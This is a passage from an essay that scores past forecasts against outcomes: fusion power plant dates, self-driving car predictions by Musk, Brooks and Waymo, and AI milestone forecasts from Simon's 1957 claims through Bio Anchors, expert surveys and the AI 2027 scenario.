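Private companies give much earlier dates than ITER. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion Energy and TAE Technologies all say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s. In June 2026, Commonwealth published papers and said they confirmed that its planned ARC plant would produce more electricity than it consumes. Other researchers replied that only results from a working reactor could validate those predictions.

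Takeda and colleagues' list includes a 2022 article reporting that most fusion companies expected no fusion power on any grid before the 2030s. The companies' forecasts have therefore barely moved in four years, which fits either an accurate forecast or a fixed delay.

Helion plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, according to *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026). In June, the company raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). By September, it was hedging on when it would sell electricity (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). A week later, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) described uncertainty over the Microsoft timeline, even as the company was adding to its funding and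 building the plant in Washington state.

These dates will test the funding argument better than the 1976 plan did, because much of the money has arrived. nuclear-news reports that private investment in fusion start-ups reached a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But the investment is spread across many companies with different designs, so no single project yet has a budget like the one ERDA planned for Logic III.

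## How did forecasts for self-driving cars miss?

Self-driving cars have partly arrived, so their forecasts are easier to score than those for fusion. In late October 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By November, Tesla was running driverless taxis in eight metro areas in Texas and Florida. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were selling driverless rides in Chinese cities by 2025. But no company claims to have a car that can drive itself anywhere.

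*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints a chart from 2017 of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and Brooks, a roboticist, reports that none of them came true. He doesn't count a car as self-driving if it relies on remote human help, so a more lenient judge might count a few as correct.

### Musk's promises

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been giving dates for self-driving since 2013. The table compares some of them with forecasts by Brooks and Waymo, as of early December 2026. Lead times run to the end of the period each forecaster named. Brooks gave the earliest dates he thought possible, so his lead times are minimums and his overrun factors are maximums. His milestones are scored on a loose standard that allows remote human help.

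| Made | Forecaster | Milestone and date | Lead time | Actual time | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | Musk | Go to sleep in the car and wake up at the destination, 2023 | 9.2 years | Not yet (12.2 years so far) | At least 1.3 |
| Oct 2015 | Musk | A Tesla with full autonomy, in about three years | 3 years | Not yet (11.1 years) | At least 3.7 |
| June 2016 | Musk | Complete autonomy in under two years, plus at least one for regulators | 3 years | Not yet (10.5 years) | At least 3.5 |
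| Jan 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, not before 2025 | At least 7 years | About 8.5 years | At most 1.2 |
| Jan 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | At least 10 years | Not yet (8.9 years) | Unknown |
| Jan 2018 | Brooks | Door-to-door driverless taxis in one major US city, not before 2032 | At least 14 years | 6–7 years | At most 0.5 |
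| Apr 2019 | Musk | Tesla robotaxis in some places, 2020 | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 4.0 |
| July 2020 | Musk | Basic functions of a car that needs no human anywhere, 2020 | 0.5 years | Not yet (6.4 years) | At least 13 |
| Jan 2025 | Musk | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin, June 2025 | 5 months | 12 months | 2.4 |
| Feb 2026 | Waymo | More than 20 additional cities, 2026 | 11 months | Nine after nine months | Unknown |

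Musk's overrun factors range from 1.3 to 13, and the smallest is for the forecast with the longest lead time. Although this pattern resembles a fixed delay, the forecasts can't show how slip varies with lead time, because most of them concern roughly the same event and differ mainly in how soon he said it would happen.

Plotting how many years away Musk put full autonomy at each forecast is more useful, though it would have misled anyone who tried it early. In October 2015, he said it was three years away. In November 2018, he said it would come "next year", which left about 1.15 years. The wait had shrunk by 0.6 years per calendar year, which under the 1/s rule implies an overrun factor of about 1.7 and arrival in October 2020. But the wait then stopped shrinking. Every year from 2019 to 2023, Musk said some form of full self-driving would come by December, always between four and 11 months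 ahead. A flat line gives no arrival date, and the October 2020 estimate was more than five years too early even for Tesla's first driverless taxis.

Those yearly promises shouldn't be counted as separate forecasts, because one person was renewing the same promise. Measured against the first driverless rides in Austin, in January 2026, their overrun factors range from about 4 to 12. His April 2019 forecast is different. He predicted that Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis in some places the following year. They came 81 months later instead of 20, an overrun factor of about 4. He also said there would be more than a million of them, but by December 4, 2026 Tesla had authorisation for 1,958 in Texas, its largest market.

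Musk's dates may not have been forecasts. In September 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors who said the dates had misled them, after the company's lawyers argued that the dates were "corporate puffery". A month later, at the unveiling of a planned Tesla robotaxi, he said that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames".

Once the technology was nearly ready, Musk's forecasts missed by only months. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, as promised, but with a safety monitor in every car, and began removing the monitors seven months later. His forecasts about scale are still slipping. In July 2025 he said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their own cars to the fleet in 2026, and in October 2026 Tesla put this off until 2027. In January 2026 he expected fully autonomous Teslas in dozens of major cities by December.

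### The first ride and the hundredth city

How late a self-driving forecast was depends on what counts as arrival. These are the results for Musk's October 2015 forecast of full autonomy in about three years:

| Milestone | When Tesla reached it | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives on public roads with nobody aboard | June 2025 | 3.2 |
| Paid rides in one city with no safety monitor | January 2026 | 3.4 |
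| The same in eight metro areas | November 2026 | 3.7 |
| An owner's car drives itself anywhere | Not yet | More than 3.7 |

The first of these was a 15-mile delivery from Tesla's Austin factory to a customer's apartment building. Service in eight metro areas followed only 17 months later.

Waymo took much longer to spread. It opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. According to Brooks, it served three cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end, and it had 15 by October 2026. A January 2016 forecast that driverless taxis were five years away would have an overrun factor of 0.95, slightly early, if judged by the Phoenix opening, and 2.2 if judged by the fifteenth city.

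A demonstration can come long before a service because it has to work only once. If a car makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles, it will complete a ten-mile demonstration 99% of the time. A thousand such cars, each driving 150 miles a day, will make 150 serious mistakes a day. To cut that to one a day, engineers have to make the software 150 times more reliable, and people watching the demonstration can't tell how much of that work is done.

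Even the number of cities is ambiguous. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in total, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Herger also relays Bloomberg's estimates of the size of each local fleet, which add up to more than 3,600 cars. Over 70% of them were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, while Houston had a little over 50 cars.

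A robotaxi service can also have more than one opening date. Waymo's services in San Diego and Tampa first admitted riders from a waiting list, then opened to anyone with the app on October 14, about six weeks later (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks after that, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area were all getting larger service areas within a week. A forecast that names only "a robotaxi service in San Diego" could resolve on any of these dates.

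### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has spent 50 years in AI and robotics and co-founded a company whose cleaning robots are in millions of homes. In 2017, he wrote about the unexpected consequences and unusual situations he thought would slow self-driving cars down. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. Many people thought he was very pessimistic.

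Most of his dates are "no earlier than" dates, which can be wrong only if the milestone comes early. For example, he said that no motorway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None has one yet, so any date up to today would have been just as correct. His scorecard is good evidence that executives were too optimistic, but it can't be used to calculate an overrun factor for the sceptics, because he never said when he expected most of the milestones to arrive.

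His biggest miss was a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like in a major US city, which he expected no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He added that it was not what everyone had been expecting, since humans were in the loop and the cars still stopped in fewer places than human drivers would.

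He also got the order wrong. He expected taxis running between marked stops, like buses, to reach 50 cities before any city had a door-to-door service. Companies instead built door-to-door services in a few places and then copied them elsewhere. Milestones that needed only a better car came sooner than he expected, but those that needed cities to change have not been reached. He predicted that by 2031 a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area so that driverless cars could operate freely there. In mid-2026 he called that prediction "in grave danger", since no city except perhaps Singapore had considered such a ban.

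How well Brooks did also depends on whether remote help disqualifies a car. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, and Brooks ruled in 2024 that its San Francisco service had not been driverless. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: agents whom passengers can call, staff who send the cars instructions, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing doors left open by passengers. Under his original standard, which rules out remote help, driverless taxis still haven't arrived. If remote help is allowed, his first taxi date, no earlier than 2021 for a restricted service in one city, is also doubtful because of Waymo's earlier service in the Phoenix suburbs.

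In that mid-2026 post he counted services that use remote operators toward his 50-city forecast, and declared the forecast correct 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. But Waymo had already tripled to 15 cities by the end of October. If it tripled again in 2027 it would have 45, so his forecast will probably still prove correct, but only by a margin of months.

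He has been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years from any realistic deployment. Tesla began running some Austin cars without safety monitors that same month, and the Cybercab carried its first paying passengers on September 3. His doubts about scale look more justified. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October, while Waymo's had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

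Brooks judges that he was a little too optimistic across all three subjects. In January 2023, he expected progress to be even slower than he had thought in 2018 and called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*.

### What stretched the schedule

Musk's forecast included a fixed delay for regulators. In June 2016 he called self-driving "a basically solved problem", said it was less than two years from completion, and added at least another year for regulators. If regulators had been the main obstacle, Tesla would have had a finished system waiting for approval. Ten years later, the software it sells to car owners still needs a driver to supervise it, so most of his error was in his estimate of the engineering time.

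Permits cause fixed delays, but mostly for one place at a time. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported in the middle of that month that regulators had not yet issued a permit. Waymo had also included Tokyo in its plans for 2026, but *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027* (Herger, 2026) reports that the launch is now due in 2027. Despite these delays, Waymo opened in four American cities in the first half of September. As in construction, permit delays would add up only if a company had to win its permits one after another.

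**Accidents.** In 2023 a human-driven car hit a person, whom a Cruise taxi then dragged for tens of feet. Brooks says that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about this and other safety problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) describes authorities ordering robotaxis off the streets because they blocked traffic, got in the way of emergency crews and occasionally injured bystanders. General Motors suspended Cruise's service late in 2023 and closed it for good in December 2024. The closure made the delay endless for any dated forecast about Cruise, which is the most extreme kind of heavy tail, but for the industry it was a setback that Waymo soon made up. Waymo has had smaller setbacks of its own, and in May 2026 it pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

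Rare situations slow progress, because a larger fleet in more cities keeps encountering new ones. Brooks describes a delivery truck on his steep street unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the truck's side. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze by, and he blocked it on foot three times before it turned around. He thinks it did so only after a remote operator stepped in.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 was rarer still, and it affected the whole fleet at once. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation step during its early deployment and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. Procedures that work for a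 small fleet can fail for a larger one, so some of the engineering has to be redone as the service grows.

**Safety evidence** takes time because a fleet has to drive enough miles to produce it. If a fleet drives three times N miles without a given kind of accident, one can be about 95% sure that such accidents happen less than once every N miles. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without one to show that its cars do better. That would take six years for 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 18 months for 4,000 cars. One fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Companies with few cars wait longest, though they most need the evidence in order to expand.

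Cost slows the rollout, much as small budgets slowed fusion. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss belongs to other businesses, but Waymo has also needed $16 billion from investors and a $5 billion loan within a year. In 2018, Brooks expected the spread of such services to depend on sensor prices, but he now thinks it will depend on how often humans have to intervene. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, meant to replace Waymo's modified Jaguars. About 300 Ojais were in service in August, less than a tenth of Waymo's fleet.

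Waymo's target for 2026 involves both fixed and proportional delays. In February it operated in six metropolitan areas and planned to add more than 20 cities by the end of the year. By late October it had added nine, about one a month when it needed two, so its pace multiplier was roughly 0.5. At that rate, the twentieth new city would open in autumn 2027, an overrun factor of about 1.8. But four of the nine opened within two weeks, so the average may be a poor guide to the next nine, and London could open as soon as it gets its permit.

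## Have forecasts of AI milestones been too early or too late?

Most forecasts for self-driving cars were too early, and so were the first forecasts of human-level AI. Since about 2021, AI forecasts have more often been too late. AI systems have passed exams, won olympiad gold medals and solved famous mathematical problems years or even decades sooner than most people expected, and in 2025 AI companies earned about twice what forecasters had predicted. Forecasts about jobs, products and politics are still often too early, so the right correction depends partly on the subject of the forecast.

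### Simon's predictions and Platt's law

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The theorem is harder to date, but a fair candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a computer program proved in 1996. Both milestones took about 39 years, an overrun factor of about 4. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't, so that overrun factor is already above 3.

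Charles Platt later observed that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away, like the joke about fusion. Alexander calls this Platt's law in *Through a Glass Darkly* and suggests why people like the number. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody will ask which line of research will succeed, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then, but it is close enough that listeners may live to see human-level AI.

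Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the claim that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. They used 95 dated predictions made since 1950, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Of these, 21 expert and 13 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed had given similar waits to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive. They also rejected the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

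The comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, which Grace (2016) describes in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The dataset had no column for expertise. It did have one for how each person had arrived at a date, and 62 entries in it read "expert authority", which seems to mean that the date rested on an expert's intuition. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation:

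| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Some of these groups are tiny, but the people trying to build general AI do seem more optimistic than the rest of the field.

AI Impacts (2015), Grace's research group, edited the same dataset and found a median wait of about 30 years. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13, so the wait didn't shrink over time, roughly as Platt's law predicts. But most of the predictions came within 20 years of each other, so this is a weak test. The six earliest all gave waits shorter than 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so Simon's generation was more optimistic. AI Impacts also found that surveys give dates about a decade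 later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

### One wrong growth rate

Many of those predictions were little more than guesses. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date instead, in a report known as Bio Anchors, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits in 2026. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train human-level AI by averaging several guesses based on the human brain and on evolution. The result was about 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) above the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time. She then estimated how fast the industry would close this gap as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and researchers found algorithms that needed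 fewer operations. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, effective compute (the number of operations adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she forecast.

If growth is steady, the wait is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth. Fixing the two errors one at a time shows how much each one mattered:

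| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2020 | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Operations corrected | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's date was later than 2042 because spending can't keep doubling forever, so her model slowed its growth. With slower spending growth, the error in the algorithm rate shifts the date much more. Suppose spending doubles every year for 12 years and then stops growing, while each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, the first 12 years cover 6.7 orders of magnitude and the other 5.3 take 20 more years, so the gap closes in about 2052. If they improve by 200% a year, the first 12 years cover 11 orders of magnitude and the gap closes in about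 2034, 18 years earlier.

Cotra based her 30% mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months, an improvement of almost 70% a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a human-level AI that nobody has built. Later research found that the measured rate can vary by a factor of ten, and that it is faster for hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements, than for easy ones like the image task. Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of the model least.

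Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so her date can't be scored yet, but her growth rates can. She made a rate error, with the right starting point but the wrong speed. On a logarithmic scale, actual progress was about 1.85 times as fast as she predicted. If the 12 orders of magnitude are right, the overrun factor will be about 0.54, before allowing for any slowdown in spending. John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030.

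The original report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research blamed this overconfidence on the model using single values for growth rates. In the example above, varying the growth rate for algorithms alone from 30% to 200% would have given dates from 2034 to 2052.

### What AI researchers expected

Grace has also surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asking many of the same questions each time. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, the 2022 survey about 740, and the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, 2,778. The table shows when they thought AI would have a 50% chance of reaching human level, with the wording of the question changed:

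| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Years away | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers differ by 69 to 104 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys, along with a possible excess of optimistic respondents. A correction of 10 or 20% means little when rewording the question can move the date this much. The changes between surveys are more informative. On the first question, the expected wait fell by 14 years between 2022 and 2023, much more than Platt's law would allow.

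The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which Alexander graded in 2023. He found that the experts' forecasts were too early for six and too late for six. AI could already transcribe speech, write simple Python programs and answer open-ended questions, which the experts had expected in 2026. But it hadn't mastered StarCraft, Angry Birds or folding laundry, which they had expected by about 2021.

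In 2022, Grace repeated the questions with the same wording, and the experts did much worse than before. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded them, all earlier than the experts had predicted. That result somewhat overstates their error, because the earliest date they had given for any milestone was 2024, so anything that had happened by 2023 was bound to count as early. Their ranges are better evidence that the forecasts were too late, because they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They had also predicted that the poker milestone was five years away, though a program had already won against champions in 2019.

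In the six years between the two surveys, the median predicted date moved three years later. The predicted wait therefore shrank by half a year per year, and the 1/s rule gives an overrun factor of 2. A forecaster who applied the rule in the summer of 2022 would have doubled the experts' waits. Three months later ChatGPT came out and reached five of the milestones, which the experts had put four to ten years away, so the true overrun factors were between 0.03 and 0.06. Alexander suspects that many experts were choosing a wait that sounded right for an easy or hard problem, regardless of the year. If so, the drift was evidence of their habits rather than of how fast AI was improving.

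The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes programmers getting whole apps from a single short prompt in December 2025, so this milestone probably came early too.

### Exams, olympiads and open problems

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in 2021 forecasters also greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They underestimated progress again in follow-up contests, and AI experts were even further off.

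In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chances they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
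| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all questions resolved so far, individual participants did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. They were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

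The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one of the seven in September 2026, after 21 months instead of 29 years, an overrun factor of about 0.06. The forecast was too late by a factor of about 17, whereas Simon's forecast that computers would prove important theorems, a much easier task, was too early by a factor of about four.

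Other forecasters were closer, but still too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had assumed that finding new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Armstrong and Sotala made a similar distinction in 2012. They argued that people can forecast "grind", meaning results that come from enough work and money, but not insight, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, like the fluid-flow problem that OpenAI's system solved. Steady growth in computing may have made some problems that once needed insight solvable by grind.

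### Forecasts one or two years ahead

Short forecasts have been more accurate. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers from 421 people. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were more optimistic than most. These are some of their median forecasts:

| Question | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
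|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
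| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters' predictions for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected scores to keep rising quickly until close to the test's ceiling. They were too pessimistic about Cybench, and Epoch AI thinks one reason is that forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

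The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 because of two errors of about equal size. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as high. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow 3.4 times over the following year, and it grew 4.75 times, 1.4 times as much. A forecaster can correct the starting figure once, since it is a level error, but repeating the growth error, which is a rate error, would make forecasts further off each year. If revenue grew steadily, it passed $16 billion after about seven months instead of 12, an overrun factor of about 0.6.

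The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also underestimated the rate of progress in 2026, when it forecast the time horizon of the best AI model. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

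Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. This matches the trend Wiblin describes up to mid-2024 for tasks at 50% success. After that, the time horizon doubled every four months. Todd thinks he made the same mistake in his own forecasts, which were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a score rising from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%.

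The panel's long-range forecasts have moved less. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. After including the 20% chance that it does not happen by then, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. That is 31 years away, almost exactly the 30 years that Platt's law predicts.

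*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and finds that they moved their predicted AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Someone who copied their latest revision in late 2025 would have moved in the opposite direction from their next one.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It says that what the misses have in common is "Timing, more than direction." In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022.

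This record can't show whether forecasts are generally too early. Nearly all the predictions say that something will happen within about a year, so they can be too early but never too late. If the authors expected an event in 12 months and it happened after two, the prediction would count as a hit. The grades by subject are more useful. With half credit for partial hits, the authors scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, which had just four predictions each.

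### Does the kind of milestone decide the direction?

Sorting the recent forecasts by subject gives a fairly consistent pattern:

| Kind of milestone | Too late | About right | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | MATH, MMLU, Cybench, olympiad gold | RE-Bench, FrontierMath in 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Unsolved mathematics | A Millennium Prize problem | | |
| Company revenue | 2025 and 2026 | | |
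| Products that replace workers | | | Radiologists, AI agents, driverless cars |
| Effects on the whole economy | Share of work done with AI help | No large effect on GDP or jobs by 2026 | |
| Politics and public opinion | | | Public concern, AI propaganda |

Some of the product examples come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. A list of loud predictions will contain many bold ones, and company leaders made several of these. Todd thinks that AI leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that what they said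 would happen in six months took six to 18, or one to three times as long.

Differences between forecasters could therefore explain part of the pattern. But the same forecasters can also err in different directions. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, forecast the next five years in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions, such as chatbots turning into agents, mostly held up, but that the surge in AI propaganda and the ideological split of the internet he expected didn't happen.

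Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2027, is a partial exception, because its technical milestones have also been running late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at 70–90% of the speed AI 2027 predicted. But AI 2027 forecast much faster progress than most people did, and even it underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

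Wiblin suggests that test scores come early because companies can train a model by trial and error on any task whose result a computer can check, including most exams, programming problems and proofs. Running a business gives much slower and vaguer feedback, and models put in charge of real shops and cafés still struggle.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on organisations than on AI's capability. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep growing quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But people have to change how they work before a new ability affects the economy, and institutions change slowly. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance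 on open-ended tasks.

The lack of a large effect on GDP or jobs fits their argument, as does the slow spread of robotaxis from city to city. Revenue is the main evidence against it. Companies have adopted AI much faster than forecasters expected, and Todd reports that 5.7% of work tasks used AI by the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4%. Fast adoption is consistent with their argument if most of the spending so far has gone on tools that fit into existing jobs. A firm can buy coding software for its programmers in an afternoon, but replacing a department means changing contracts, responsibilities and the jobs of everyone who deals with it. If that is right, revenue forecasts should stop being too low once firms have made the easy purchases, while forecasts of mass job losses should continue to be too early.

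The direction of the error for any one kind of milestone can also change over time. Simon was too early on chess and theorems, the 2016 experts were about as often too early as too late, and the 2022 experts were far too late. Forecasters have started to catch up. Todd says his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, when he switched to the faster trend, and the AI Digest forecasters, who had often extended recent trends, were already close on most tests. A forecaster who moves every date for a test score earlier because of the misses since 2021 could easily overshoot, as the AI Digest forecasters did on SWE-bench Verified.

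## What happened when forecasters corrected AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 and has been correcting it ever since. Its researchers measured how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario, stretched the remaining dates to match, and adjusted the results by judgement. They graded the scenario overall in February and August 2026, and both times found that progress was behind it. In November, they concluded from evidence inside Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research more than the scenario had predicted for that date, and they moved their forecasts back to 2027.

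### The scenario and its timeline model

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows a fictional American AI company from 2025 to the end of 2027. Early in 2027 its AI takes over all of the company's coding. Research then accelerates, and by the end of the year the AI is superintelligent.

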